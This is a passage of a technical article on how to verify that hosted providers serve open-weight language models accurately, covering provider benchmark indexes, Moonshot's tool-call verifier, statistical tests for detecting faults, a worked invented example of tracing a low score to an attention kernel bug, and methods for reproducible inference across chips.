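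That lowest score belonged to CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models, so Willison attributed it to the compression. Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, so the model ran at medium effort when Artificial Analysis had requested high. After Microsoft updated its servers, the score rose to 93.3%. Amazon's result had no public explanation at the time.

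Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a regular index in August 2026. It runs each model's official weights on its own machines as a reference and expresses every provider's result as a percentage of that reference. The index averages three tests:

- 500 tool-calling tasks, run three times
- 250 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run ten times
- 25 questions about long documents, run ten times at first and 25 times since version 1.1, which appeared in November 2026

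The table sets the AIME medians beside the newer results, which come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Provider | AIME, first test (August 2025) | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Index v1.1 (% of reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104 |
| Nebius (Base) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102 |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98 |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97 |
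| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97 |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93 |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92 |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90 |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81 |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% | 78 |

Of the five providers missing from the table, Scaleway scores 98% and the other four score between 99% and 100%. Amazon moved from the bottom of the second AIME test to the top of the index, while Together AI fell from joint first to second from last. The tests are different, so these moves don't prove that either service changed, but they make a year-old comparison a poor guide to choosing a provider.

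A score of 104% is probably due more to chance than to a better copy of the model, which suggests that gaps of a few points mean little. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes a 95% confidence interval for each provider, based on how much its repeated runs vary. If 15 providers all matched the reference exactly, a test at the 95% level would still flag at least one of them 54% of the time. Runs made over a few days also cannot show how much a service varies over a month.

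The average can also hide a single broken part. On the tool-calling test, some providers of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% against the reference's 37%, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the way they parse and format tool calls. That is 59% of the reference. A provider with this one weakness and perfect results elsewhere would get

$$\frac{59 + 100 + 100}{3} \approx 86\%$$

although its copy of the model might compute every logit correctly.

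For GLM-5.2, the main problem was the limit on answer length. The providers with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less on Humanity's Last Exam. Unusually short answers are a useful warning because an evaluator can count tokens without grading anything. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference.

Other models vary less. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* page lists scores of 93% to 102% for ten services. Databricks, which scored lowest, accepts about 205,000 tokens of context, while the other nine accept about 1.05 million. The shorter context may have lowered its score, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

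None of these explanations involves a faulty or imprecise chip, but the index could hardly identify one, because each provider differs from its reference in engine, settings and limits as well as hardware. The reference for gpt-oss-120b runs on eight NVIDIA B200s. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova use chips of their own design and score 92%, 90% and 99%. These scores put an upper limit on how much those chips degrade the model's output, since a chip that garbled it could not score 90%. They do not show how much of Cerebras's 8-point shortfall or Groq's 10-point shortfall is due to the chip.

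### Moonshot's test of its resellers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes the models' weights and also sells access to the models. After complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls on other companies' services, Moonshot built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service.

One measure is schema accuracy, the share of tool calls whose arguments have the required fields and types. The other asks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does at Moonshot. If the provider's replies contain $A$ tool calls, Moonshot's contain $B$, and $M$ requests led to a call at both, the score is

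$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{A + B}$$

The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025 for K2 0905. Moonshot accepts an $F_1$ above 80% for this version.

| Service | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | at least 80% |
| vLLM, as published | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
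| SGLang, as published | 1,269 | 73.1% | at least 80% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72.5% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The two measures identify different problems. Baseten and Together called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of their calls had malformed arguments. Their error rates are so close to those of the two open-source engines that each provider was probably running one of those engines without extra corrections. Groq's calls were all well formed, but its $F_1$ implies that Groq and Moonshot both called a tool on about 805 requests, which is only 63% of the requests that led to a call at Moonshot. For Nebius, the same calculation gives 38%.

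Moonshot's advice to providers explains part of the gap in schema accuracy. Kimi K2 expects the identifiers of earlier tool calls in a particular format, and other formats can lead it to write calls that the engine cannot parse. Moonshot's own service renames the identifiers before passing them to the model. Moonshot also recommends guided decoding, in which the engine blocks any token that would break the required output format. A company that ran the published weights perfectly could still fall short of the reference, because the reference includes some repair work in addition to the model.

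The test is also noisy. When Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly, the average $F_1$ was 84% for K2 0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking, a reasoning version. If two runs each made about 1,960 calls, an $F_1$ of 76% means they disagreed on whether to call a tool in nearly a quarter of the 4,000 requests. Moonshot's pass mark for K2 Thinking is 73%, not far above the 66% that a service would score by calling a tool on every request. Chutes came close to doing that, with 3,657 calls against Moonshot's 1,958, and scored 68.1%.

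Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader test that has since replaced this one. Many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the new test first checks that a service enforces the right ones. It then runs image tests, the tool-call test and AIME 2025, whose long answers can expose cache errors and quantisation damage that don't show up in short answers. Moonshot also uses a coding benchmark but has not released that part. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of providers, but the announcement gives scores only for its own service, including 98.4% on AIME. The November 2025 table is therefore old evidence about companies that may have fixed their services since. Moonshot also competes with the companies it tests, which is another reason to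 repeat the test independently. It has published half of the requests so that others can do this.

### Repeating fixed prompts

The cheapest test an outside user can run is to save a few dozen prompts, send them regularly at temperature zero and compare the replies with earlier ones. Prompts with short answers work best, because long answers diverge even when the service is working normally. If the usual answer to a prompt changes one day and stays changed, the provider has probably altered something. Two groups of answers that alternate within an hour suggest two kinds of machine, although changes in batching can also produce that pattern.

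Repeating the same prompts cannot detect an error that was there from the start, or a later change that doesn't affect the answers to those prompts. A provider could also recognise a well-known set of prompts and treat it specially. Mixing in new prompts of the same type makes this harder.

### Counting valid tool calls

Measuring the validity rate requires no reference model, since a program can check each call against the tool's description. The measurement is also fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for 1,300 calls and a true rate of 95%. A low rate usually indicates a problem in the chat template or the code that parses calls. A high rate is weak evidence that the arithmetic is correct, because guided decoding can force even a badly damaged model to produce well-formed calls with the wrong contents.

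The evaluator has to decide what counts as a reply. Tang and Zheng sorted every turn of their coding agents into five classes: valid calls, calls to nonexistent tools, unparseable text, ordinary prose, and no response. They could identify the last class only by searching for the generic error sentence that their test program saved in place of a missing reply. Their experiments mostly used models on local machines, but a hosted service that times out or limits requests can distort a score in the same way.

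Averaging can also distort the rate. The smallest Qwen model Tang and Zheng tested produced valid calls in 85% of all turns, but the average of the rates from its eight runs was 34%. Seven runs failed within a turn or two, while one continued for 41 turns, repeating valid calls. Giving each task equal weight prevents one long loop from dominating the result.

### Comparing token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the chosen token and a few alternatives. An evaluator with a reference copy of the model can send the same prompts to both and compare the log probabilities at the first token, before the texts can diverge. This test is far more sensitive than comparing text. If a token has a probability of 60% on the reference and 50% at the provider, both may well return that token in a single reply, but its log probabilities differ by 0.18. Most of the self-hosted engines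 that Pape and colleagues compared differed by less than 0.01.

Large differences on every prompt suggest different weights, coarse quantisation or a different chat template. The evaluator can rule out the template if the service accepts raw text or token IDs. The 0.01 figure comes from FP16 models on an NVIDIA H100, so it is not a suitable threshold for every hosted service. Running the reference on two or three different stacks gives a better estimate of the normal range of differences.

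This test cannot find faults that occur after the engine has computed the probabilities. It could have missed the Claude bug that dropped the most probable token, if the reported probabilities were computed before that step. It also misses low limits on answer length and broken tool parsing, because neither changes the first token. The test also needs token probabilities, which many services don't return.

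### Comparing two samples of text

An evaluator without access to probabilities can collect many replies to the same prompt from the provider and from the reference, then test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues proposed this method for language model services in 2024 and called it Model Equality Testing. Li and colleagues explain that the concern was that a provider might quantise, watermark or fine-tune the model it advertises.

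Such a test needs a measure of how similar two replies are. It then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

$$D = \overline{s}_{\text{ref, ref}} + \overline{s}_{\text{prov, prov}} - 2\,\overline{s}_{\text{ref, prov}}$$

If $s$ is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, $D$ estimates the sum of $(p_a - q_a)^2$ over all possible replies $a$, where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities that the reference and the provider return $a$. To judge whether $D$ is large, the evaluator pools the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates $D$, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the sets differ at the usual 5% significance level. Long texts are almost never identical, so an $s$ that gives credit for partial overlap works better for them.

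The test needs about 385 replies from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 50% in one answer's probability. With many more replies, it begins to detect differences that do not matter. Replacing one working NVIDIA chip with another can move a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, which the test would detect with about 15,000 replies from each side. A significant result therefore shows only that the two services differ. To learn whether the difference matters, the evaluator has to look at its size, and preferably at its effect on graded answers, as Artificial Analysis and Moonshot do.

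### How many requests it takes to see a rare fault

All these tests work best against faults that affect most requests. If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests, independently of one another, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

For this to reach 95%, $n$ must be at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

An evaluator needs 299 requests for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that affects 1% of requests, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. An evaluator who sees no fault in 299 requests can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

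These numbers assume that the evaluator recognises every affected reply. A Thai word in an English answer is easy to recognise, but if only half of the affected replies look odd, $f$ falls to 0.5% and the number rises to 598. A fault that turns correct answers into plausible wrong ones is much harder to find. At a rate of 1%, it would lower a true score of 80% to 79.2%. Detecting that drop by comparing two average scores, again with an 80% chance of success, would take about 40,000 requests for each average.

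The requests may not be independent either. Providers often send related requests to the same server, because it has already cached the start of the conversation. Suppose one server in 100 is defective and spoils every reply. If each request goes to a randomly chosen server, an evaluator who sends 299 requests has a 95% chance of finding the fault. If all the requests belong to one session that stays on one server, the chance is only 1%, however many the evaluator sends. With thirty sessions of ten requests each, the chance is 26%.

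With a hosted model, the number of separate server assignments has to reach 299. An evaluator cannot see the assignments but can make them more varied by opening new connections, beginning the prompts differently, and spreading the run over several days and times of day. If the evaluator saves the time and request identifier of every reply, the provider can use them to check whether the odd replies came from the same machine.

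## Tracing a low score to the chip, the software or the model

An evaluator who controls the machines can look inside them for the cause of a bad score, which symptoms alone rarely identify. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang that had damaged the output without raising an error. About 31% were in the engine's general logic, 26% in the code for a particular model, 24% in kernels and 19% in rounding. One of these bugs cut Gemma 3's accuracy on a benchmark by nearly 30%. Developers followed wrong explanations for months before they found that vLLM was restricting attention to nearby text in every layer, when it should have done so in only some.

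It helps to check possible causes in a fixed order, starting with the easiest to test. In an invented example, an evaluator runs one model on two chips, using the same 200 questions, greedy decoding, the same engine version and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. The model gets 156 questions right (78%) on chip A, the reference, and 82 (41%) on chip B.

### Check that the run is valid

Verma's order for classifying failed runs starts with very basic matters. Verma would have the evaluator confirm that:

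1. the results file exists and contains the expected measurements;
2. the engine has produced a real answer, not just a status message;
3. the run used the intended chips, and earlier runs had released their memory;
4. the machine can see the right model files;
5. the versions of the engine, tokenizer, template and libraries match the run's record;
6. the raw answers and their grades look plausible.

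A low score is not evidence about the model until chip and software failures have been ruled out. Verma met most of these failures in practice. One command with a wrong path finished without an error but measured nothing. One server listed its models correctly but could not generate text.

The grader needs checking too. Verma generated Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K once, then graded the same text with three rules for finding the final answer. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. If two chips lead a model to word its answers differently, a fragile rule can produce a gap in scores. Grading both runs with a second rule takes minutes. In the example, the gap stays the same under the second rule.

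### Read the answers

The evaluator now reads chip B's answers and finds that 82 are broken. Of these, 57 loop, repeating themselves up to the length limit, and 25 turn into random symbols or characters from other scripts. Chip B also has 82 correct answers, which is a coincidence. Chip A has only three broken answers, all of them loops, on questions where B loops as well.

| Questions | Number | Right on A | Right on B |
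|---|---|---|---|
| Broken on B | 82 | 68 | 0 |
| Intact on B | 118 | 88 | 82 |
| All | 200 | 156 | 82 |

Chip B has 74 fewer correct answers than the other chip, and 68 of those coincide with broken output. The remaining 6 are a net difference on the intact questions, and a statistical test is needed to judge whether they are more than ordinary drift. This split is meaningful only if the evaluator defines "broken" before looking at the grades and applies the same definition to both chips. Otherwise, the evaluator may call an answer broken because it is wrong.

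An answer can hit the length limit without being broken or wrong. In Verma's sweep, changing only the limit moved Qwen3-8B's score from 0.08% to 93.18%. With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the answers finished, yet 51.55% were correct, so at least a tenth of all the answers must have given the right result before the limit cut them off.

So the evaluator has to read the unfinished answers as well as count them. An answer with sensible working that stops mid-sentence needs a higher token limit. In the example, doubling the limit to 8,192 tokens fixes none of the 57 repeating answers, which rules out the limit as the cause.

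Dropping the broken answers and scoring the rest would be a mistake, because longer and harder questions may break more often. There was no obvious sign of that here, since A correctly answered 83% of the questions that broke on B and 75% of the others. But if the fault had hit harder questions, A might have solved only 50 of the 82 affected. With the same overall score of 78%, A would then have solved 106 of the other 118. If B solved 100 of those 118, its score on intact answers would be 85%, higher than A's overall score, even though B did worse than A on the same questions. A fair comparison has to score both chips on the same questions, and even then it covers only the part of the benchmark that B can handle.

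### Compare the prompts token by token

Both machines must receive the same input. AWS's *Debugging accuracy issues*, a guide for Amazon's Trainium chips, puts the tokenizer first in its list of components to compare, because even a small tokenizer update can produce different token IDs for the same text. Gu and colleagues traced a drop in Gemma 3's GSM8K score on vLLM to a single missing beginning-of-sequence token. On Ollama, duplicating that token lowered scores.

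Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, which can cause a false alarm about hardware. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the change of date made up to 37.60% of outputs appear to depend on the GPU. Cooper and colleagues found that runs on the same GPU with different random seeds also seemed to disagree, which made the hardware look erratic.

The disagreement affected the researchers' corrected kernels as much as the ordinary ones, so it probably came from something other than the kernels. Holding the date in the model's template constant removed the disagreement, and the other two models they tested have no date in their templates.

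The evaluator should save the token IDs that reach the model on each machine and compare them with a program, because different token sequences can look the same on screen. In the example, the IDs match on all 200 questions, which rules out the template and the tokenizer as causes of the low score.

### Rerun with one part changed

A full benchmark is unnecessarily slow for the next tests. AWS recommends reducing the problem to one prompt, greedy decoding and the shortest output that still shows the failure. Using ten of the 68 questions where A's answer was right and B's was broken would be safer than using one, in case the fault has more than one form. The evaluator should send them one at a time. If that change alone fixes the answers, the likely trigger is the batch size or another request in the batch.

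Each rerun then changes one part of the stack.

| Rerun | If the breakage remains | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Same machine | Not a passing error | Intermittent defect, or an effect of batching or timing |
| Another unit of chip B, same software | Not a defect in one unit | Probably a defective unit, once drivers and settings match |
| Another type of chip, same engine | Weights, prompt, or engine code that both chips use | Chip B or the code written for it |
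| Chip B, another engine | Chip, driver, or a library that both engines use | The original engine or its kernels for chip B |

In the example, the same questions fail on a rerun and on another unit of chip B, so a defective unit is very unlikely. They work on chip A, and they also work on chip B with a different engine, so a general flaw in chip B is very unlikely too. This points to the code that the original engine runs on chip B. The owner of the iPhone that printed gibberish never tried a second iPhone of the same model, so readers could still argue about the cause.

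Two machines often differ in their operating system as well as their chip. To separate these effects, Niimi ran a second Mac under two versions of macOS, one of which matched the first Mac's. Comparing the two Macs under the same version tested the effect of the chip, and comparing the second Mac's results under both versions tested the effect of the operating system.

Changing the engine replaces hundreds of components at once, so it narrows the search without finishing it. The next step is to stay with the faulty engine and switch off one feature at a time. Gu and colleagues found that developers did this in more than 60% of the bugs they studied, and compared the engine with another in about half. Three features deserve an early test:

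- **Prefix caching.** AWS describes a typical sign of a cache fault: the same prompt gives one result on its first run and another on later runs.
- **Speculative decoding**, in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. A faulty check lets through an occasional wrong token.
- **Splitting the model across chips.** One bug in Gu and colleagues' collection garbled Qwen3.5-4B's output when SGLang divided the model between two chips, because the code passed mismatched arguments.

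These reruns can also suggest that the model itself is the cause. On the 118 intact questions, A gave 30 wrong answers. If other chips and engines also give complete, readable and wrong answers to those questions, the best explanation is a real limit of the model. But a damaged weights file or a wrong template would also cause errors on every machine. Before attributing the errors to the model, the evaluator should compare the files' checksums with the publisher's and check whether the reference run comes close to the developer's own score.

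### Feed both machines the same text

Comparing the logits from two machines shows where the computation goes wrong. The comparison doesn't work on freely generated answers, because once the two texts differ, the machines are processing different inputs. AWS's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design* describes the usual remedy, teacher forcing, which feeds both machines the same fixed text one token at a time, regardless of which tokens they would have generated. A difference in logits at the 500th token then can't be caused by the machines having generated different tokens at the 60th.

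The logits will still differ slightly, so the evaluator needs to know how much difference is normal. AWS runs the model three times: in FP32 on a CPU, in BF16 on a CPU and in BF16 on the Trainium chip. The FP32 run serves as the correct answer, and the BF16 run on the CPU shows how much error the number format causes by itself. Gu and colleagues use the same idea and express it as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{test}} - y_{\text{FP32}} \rVert}{\lVert x_{\text{BF16}} - y_{\text{FP32}} \rVert}$$

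Here $x_{\text{test}}$ is the result from the suspect machine, $x_{\text{BF16}}$ and $y_{\text{FP32}}$ are the reference results in BF16 and FP32, and the bars stand for the size of a list of numbers, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. A ratio near 1 means the suspect machine is about as accurate as BF16 allows.

Gu and colleagues calculated this ratio for individual parts of the model. In sound parts, 99% of the ratios were below 1.41. In parts containing nine real bugs, they ranged from 3.13 to 1,093.75. This gap suggests that the ratio can help identify faulty parts, but nine bugs are too few to establish that every fault produces a ratio above 3. AWS's *Accuracy debugger tools* treats ratios between 1 and 2 as borderline, since compiling the model for a different maximum length can produce them without any bug.

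False alarms often come from leaving out the BF16 reference. An evaluator who compares a chip running in BF16 directly with an FP32 reference will find a small, consistent error at every token and may report ordinary rounding as a fault.

The opposite mistake is also possible. AWS's test passes a chip if any one of three conditions holds, and one of them is that the chip's errors have nearly the same distribution as the BF16 reference's errors. The measure of overlap is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions, and the pass mark is 0.99. Suppose that 1% of the errors are enormous and the rest match the reference exactly. The coefficient is then

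$$\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$$

and the chip passes. AWS also reports the ratio at each token, and an evaluator who is hunting a rare fault should look there.

The position of the first bad token narrows the search further:

| Pattern | Where AWS suggests looking |
|---|---|
| Wrong from the first generated token | Loading of the weights, embedding (the table of token vectors), attention over the prompt |
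| First token right, later tokens wrong | Cache of earlier tokens, attention during generation, position encoding |
| Wrong only at certain positions | Position encoding, or the mask that controls which tokens attention can use |

In the example, the evaluator feeds chip A's correct answers to both machines. On chip B the ratio stays near 1.1 until prompt and answer together reach 1,024 tokens, then jumps to about 40. In the full run, the evaluator finds that all 82 broken answers passed 1,024 tokens and none of the 118 intact ones did. Length therefore explains which answers broke, and the intact answers don't show how chip B handles longer texts.

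The suspect machine has to process the text one token at a time, as it does when generating. Processing the whole text in one pass is several times faster, but it uses the prompt-processing kernels, so it would not reveal a fault that occurs only during generation.

The reference machine is free to use the fast method. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, take a finished answer and run it through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. With greedy decoding, they calculate for each token

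$$\delta = z_{\text{best}} - z_{\text{written}}$$

where $z_{\text{best}}$ is the reference's highest logit and $z_{\text{written}}$ is its logit for the token in the answer. If both machines prefer the same token, $\delta$ is zero. A near tie that went the other way gives a small value, and a nonsensical token gives a large one. This needs only the text from the suspect machine, so it also works when the engine does not reveal its logits. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, sound machines agreed with the reference on more than 98% of tokens.

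The evaluator has to measure the normal range of $\delta$ on every type of chip they accept, which makes the test less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted both A100s and H200s for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method still detected large faults but was poor at distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from the intended 1.0. The reference chip can probably come from another maker. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared the internal values of a 7-billion-parameter model on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090, and the differences were small compared with those from quantisation.

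### Tell the model's own loops from a chip's

Repetition has to be treated separately because some models often loop on sound hardware. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It counted an answer as a loop if any 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive pieces of text, appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its larger teacher model looped in 4%. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76%.

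Most of the models also looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. If a third of a model's answers loop on a hard benchmark run on a new chip, that may be normal behaviour.

The simplest test is to run the same questions on both chips and compare which ones cause loops. In the example, chip A loops on 3 questions and chip B on 57, including the same 3. Those 3 loops most likely come from the model, and they explain none of the gap in scores, since A got these questions wrong too. The 54 loops that occur only on B suggest a fault in the chip or its software. A single such loop would prove little, because one flipped near tie between tokens can send a working machine into a loop that another avoids.

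Raising the temperature gives a further hint about whether repetitive output comes from the model or a faulty kernel. Pipis and colleagues found that loops became much rarer as the temperature rose, because random sampling lets the model leave a repeated phrase. A kernel that computes wrong logits does so at any temperature, so the output may stop repeating but should still be nonsense.

For a firmer answer, the evaluator can cut chip B's text just before the repetition begins and have chip A continue from there. Pipis and colleagues did this with two models, and the teacher made progress after taking over from the smaller model just before a loop. Running the same weights on both chips isolates the effect of the stack. If chip A falls into the same loop, the cause is the model, but if it continues sensibly across many cases, the cause is chip B's stack.

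The text should be cut before the loop, because the evidence is in the tokens that lead into the first repetition. The more often a phrase has appeared, the higher the probability a model assigns to it appearing again. Once the text contains a few repetitions, a sound chip A may continue them, and $\delta$ will be close to zero throughout the loop, even if a fault on chip B started it.

### Find the first wrong operation

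The evaluator now knows which tokens go wrong. To find the operation responsible, they run the same short text through the model on both machines and record the output of every component: the embedding, each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks, and the final multiplication that produces the logits. They then calculate $R$ for each component in the order the model runs them.

An error in one component spreads to everything after it, so the largest ratio is not necessarily at the source. Gu and colleagues look for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. If the ratio spikes at one component and immediately returns to normal, the comparison has usually matched up the wrong numbers. This happens easily because engines arrange the same calculation differently. For instance, Hugging Face transformers computes three inputs to attention separately, while vLLM computes them in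 one multiplication, so anyone comparing the two has to join the three first.

Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, uses a language model for this matching. On 17 real bugs, its list of three suspected components included the faulty one in 80% of single attempts, and each case cost about $30. Ekka needs the error to recur in the same place, so it is poorly suited to defective chips and bugs that depend on timing.

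AWS's *Accuracy Debugging Design* describes a similar comparison for Trainium. By default, the comparison fails a component when its ratio reaches 3, which would have narrowly caught the mildest of Gu and colleagues' nine bugs, which had a ratio of 3.13. Memory is a practical obstacle, because the machine holds FP32 and BF16 copies of the model together. AWS recommends at least three times the model's size, or about 420 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters.

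The diagnostic tools can themselves raise a false alarm or hide a real fault. AWS's software saves reference results under the model's name and the prompts, without checking the weights. If the weights are later updated, it compares the new model with the old one, and a working chip appears to fail. Recording can also change the program being observed. AWS warns that capturing every component can force the software to recompile the model, and the compiler bug that affected Claude on TPUs came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. The evaluator should therefore confirm that the fault still appears while recording is on.

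The first component whose output differs between chips may be working correctly. Cooper and colleagues traced the only token that flipped among 381,426 positions in a GSM8K test of Qwen3-4B. They had replaced the model's matrix multiplications with kernels that gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip. The first difference, of about 0.00000006, appeared in the first layer's attention, where the H100 used a different kernel from the other two chips and so rounded differently. The difference grew through the later layers and flipped the token at a position where two tokens were exactly tied. No component was faulty, and the final answer was the same on all three chips.

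In the invented example, the inputs to the first layer's attention have ratios near 1.1. From the 1,025th token onwards, the attention output has a ratio of 25, and the ratios of all later components stay high. The likely cause is the kernel that computes attention over the cached tokens.

### Test the operation on its own

The last test runs that operation alone, on known inputs, and compares the result with the same calculation in FP32 on a CPU. Niimi's study of matrix multiplication on Apple GPUs is a good model for this, though it used 64-bit numbers for the reference. For each matrix in a batch, Niimi calculated the error as

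$$e = \frac{\max \lvert Y - Y^* \rvert}{\max \lvert Y^* \rvert}$$

where $Y$ is the chip's result and $Y^*$ is the reference. The limit for an acceptable error came from the chip itself. Niimi measured the largest error at a small size, where the operation worked, and allowed ten times that, with a minimum of 0.000001 for FP32 and 0.001 for FP16. The silent failures had errors above 1, so the exact limit hardly mattered.

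Niimi also regenerated the inputs on the CPU instead of copying them back from the GPU. If the GPU had received damaged inputs and the reference had used the same damaged copy, the two results would have matched, hiding the fault.

The evaluator in the example tests attention with 512, 1,023, 1,024, 1,025 and 2,048 cached tokens. The errors are tiny up to 1,024 tokens and close to 1 beyond that, on both units of chip B and in every repetition. A defective chip would rarely fail at such a regular boundary, and two units are unlikely to share the defect. Rounding does not produce errors this large. That leaves a kernel that mishandles cached tokens past the first 1,024, and the evaluator can send the kernel's developers a test of a few lines.

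An operation that passes when tested alone may still be the cause, because some bugs, like the one on Claude's TPUs, appear only when the operation runs with particular others. The evaluator should therefore add the surrounding operations one by one until the error returns. Errors that occur on only one unit and at changing positions suggest silent data corruption, so the evaluator should take that unit out of service and repeat its runs on another.

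To test a repair, AWS recommends rerunning the original prompt, then five to ten others that had failed, and then a standard benchmark, because a change that fixes one prompt can break others. The table of broken and intact answers also gives a target score. On the intact questions, chip B got 82 right for every 88 on chip A. If that proportion holds for the 68 answers B lost to breakage, B should regain about 63 of them and score roughly 145 out of 200. A score of 110 would mean that a second fault remains.

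## Making outputs match across chips, and what it costs

When two working machines produce different text, an evaluator can often make their outputs match by changing how the software does its arithmetic. Most methods slow the model down, some severalfold, and few guarantee a match between different types of chip. It therefore makes sense to decide first how closely the outputs need to match for the evaluation.

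### Three levels of reproducibility

Verma separates three levels and gives each its own test.

| Level | What has to agree | Test | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Average scores, within a stated range | Repeated runs | Research claims |
| Task-level | Graded results, within a tolerance set in advance | Paired comparison on the same questions | Changing the software behind a product |
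| Bitwise replay | Every token | Exact comparison | Tracing a bug, auditing an answer |

Two runs can have nearly the same average score even when many of their outputs differ. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran the 1,319 GSM8K problems through SGLang's normal mode on four H100s, with 8 requests at a time, then 64, then all 1,319. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%), but the score stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16, and the score varied by 0.3 points. The normal mode is therefore adequate for anyone who needs only an average score on this benchmark.

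Task-level agreement can hide new errors, because gains offset them in the average. When Verma switched on prefix caching, 34% to 47% of the texts changed, but average scores moved by less than a point. In that test, 1% to 2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. Those new errors may be unacceptable in a medical product even if they are acceptable on a leaderboard.

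Bitwise replay is much easier on one machine than on two different ones. *OPEN-1B* (2026) calls a computation deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine, and bitwise reproducible if different hardware also returns exactly the same bits. The "deterministic modes" of inference engines guarantee only the same result on the same machine.

### Use the same generation of chip

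The easiest way to get identical results is to use the same type of chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran one long prompt through a 7-billion-parameter model on several NVIDIA chips. Two versions of the H100 and an H200 produced exactly the same internal values, as did two versions of the A100. The A100 and the A40 did not match, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so two chips from the same generation won't necessarily produce identical results.

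*EigenAI* (2026) reports that outputs matched 100% of the time between separate machines with the same model of GPU, and 0% of the time between an A100 and an H100. Its operators also had to use the same driver and container on every machine. Outputs can still differ on the same model of GPU if the batch size varies, as Yuan and colleagues showed with A100s.

### FP32 and LayerCast

Near-ties between tokens flip less often at higher precision. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but say it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 GB in FP32 and 16 GB in BF16.

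LayerCast, a modification of vLLM, stores the weights of the matrix multiplications in BF16 and calculates in FP32, making a temporary FP32 copy of the weights involved just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts differed between configurations.

With LayerCast, the order of addition still depends on the kernels each chip uses. Results therefore still round differently across chips, but in a much later digit. Cooper and colleagues compared the gap between the top two logits on an A100 and an L40S. With LayerCast, the gap was bitwise identical at only 4% of positions, but the typical difference was 0.000018, about 3,500 times smaller than in BF16. The top token can therefore flip only when the two logits are extremely close, which is rare but possible.

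### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share the batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the kernel slower, because it can't split its sums in the fastest way for each batch size. For one matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines' published kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA's cuBLAS reached 527 trillion.

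vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes that use such kernels, enabled with `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` in vLLM and `--enable-deterministic-inference` in SGLang. Several studies have measured the slowdown, including *BlockLock* (2026).

| Measured by | Engine | Models | Time relative to normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
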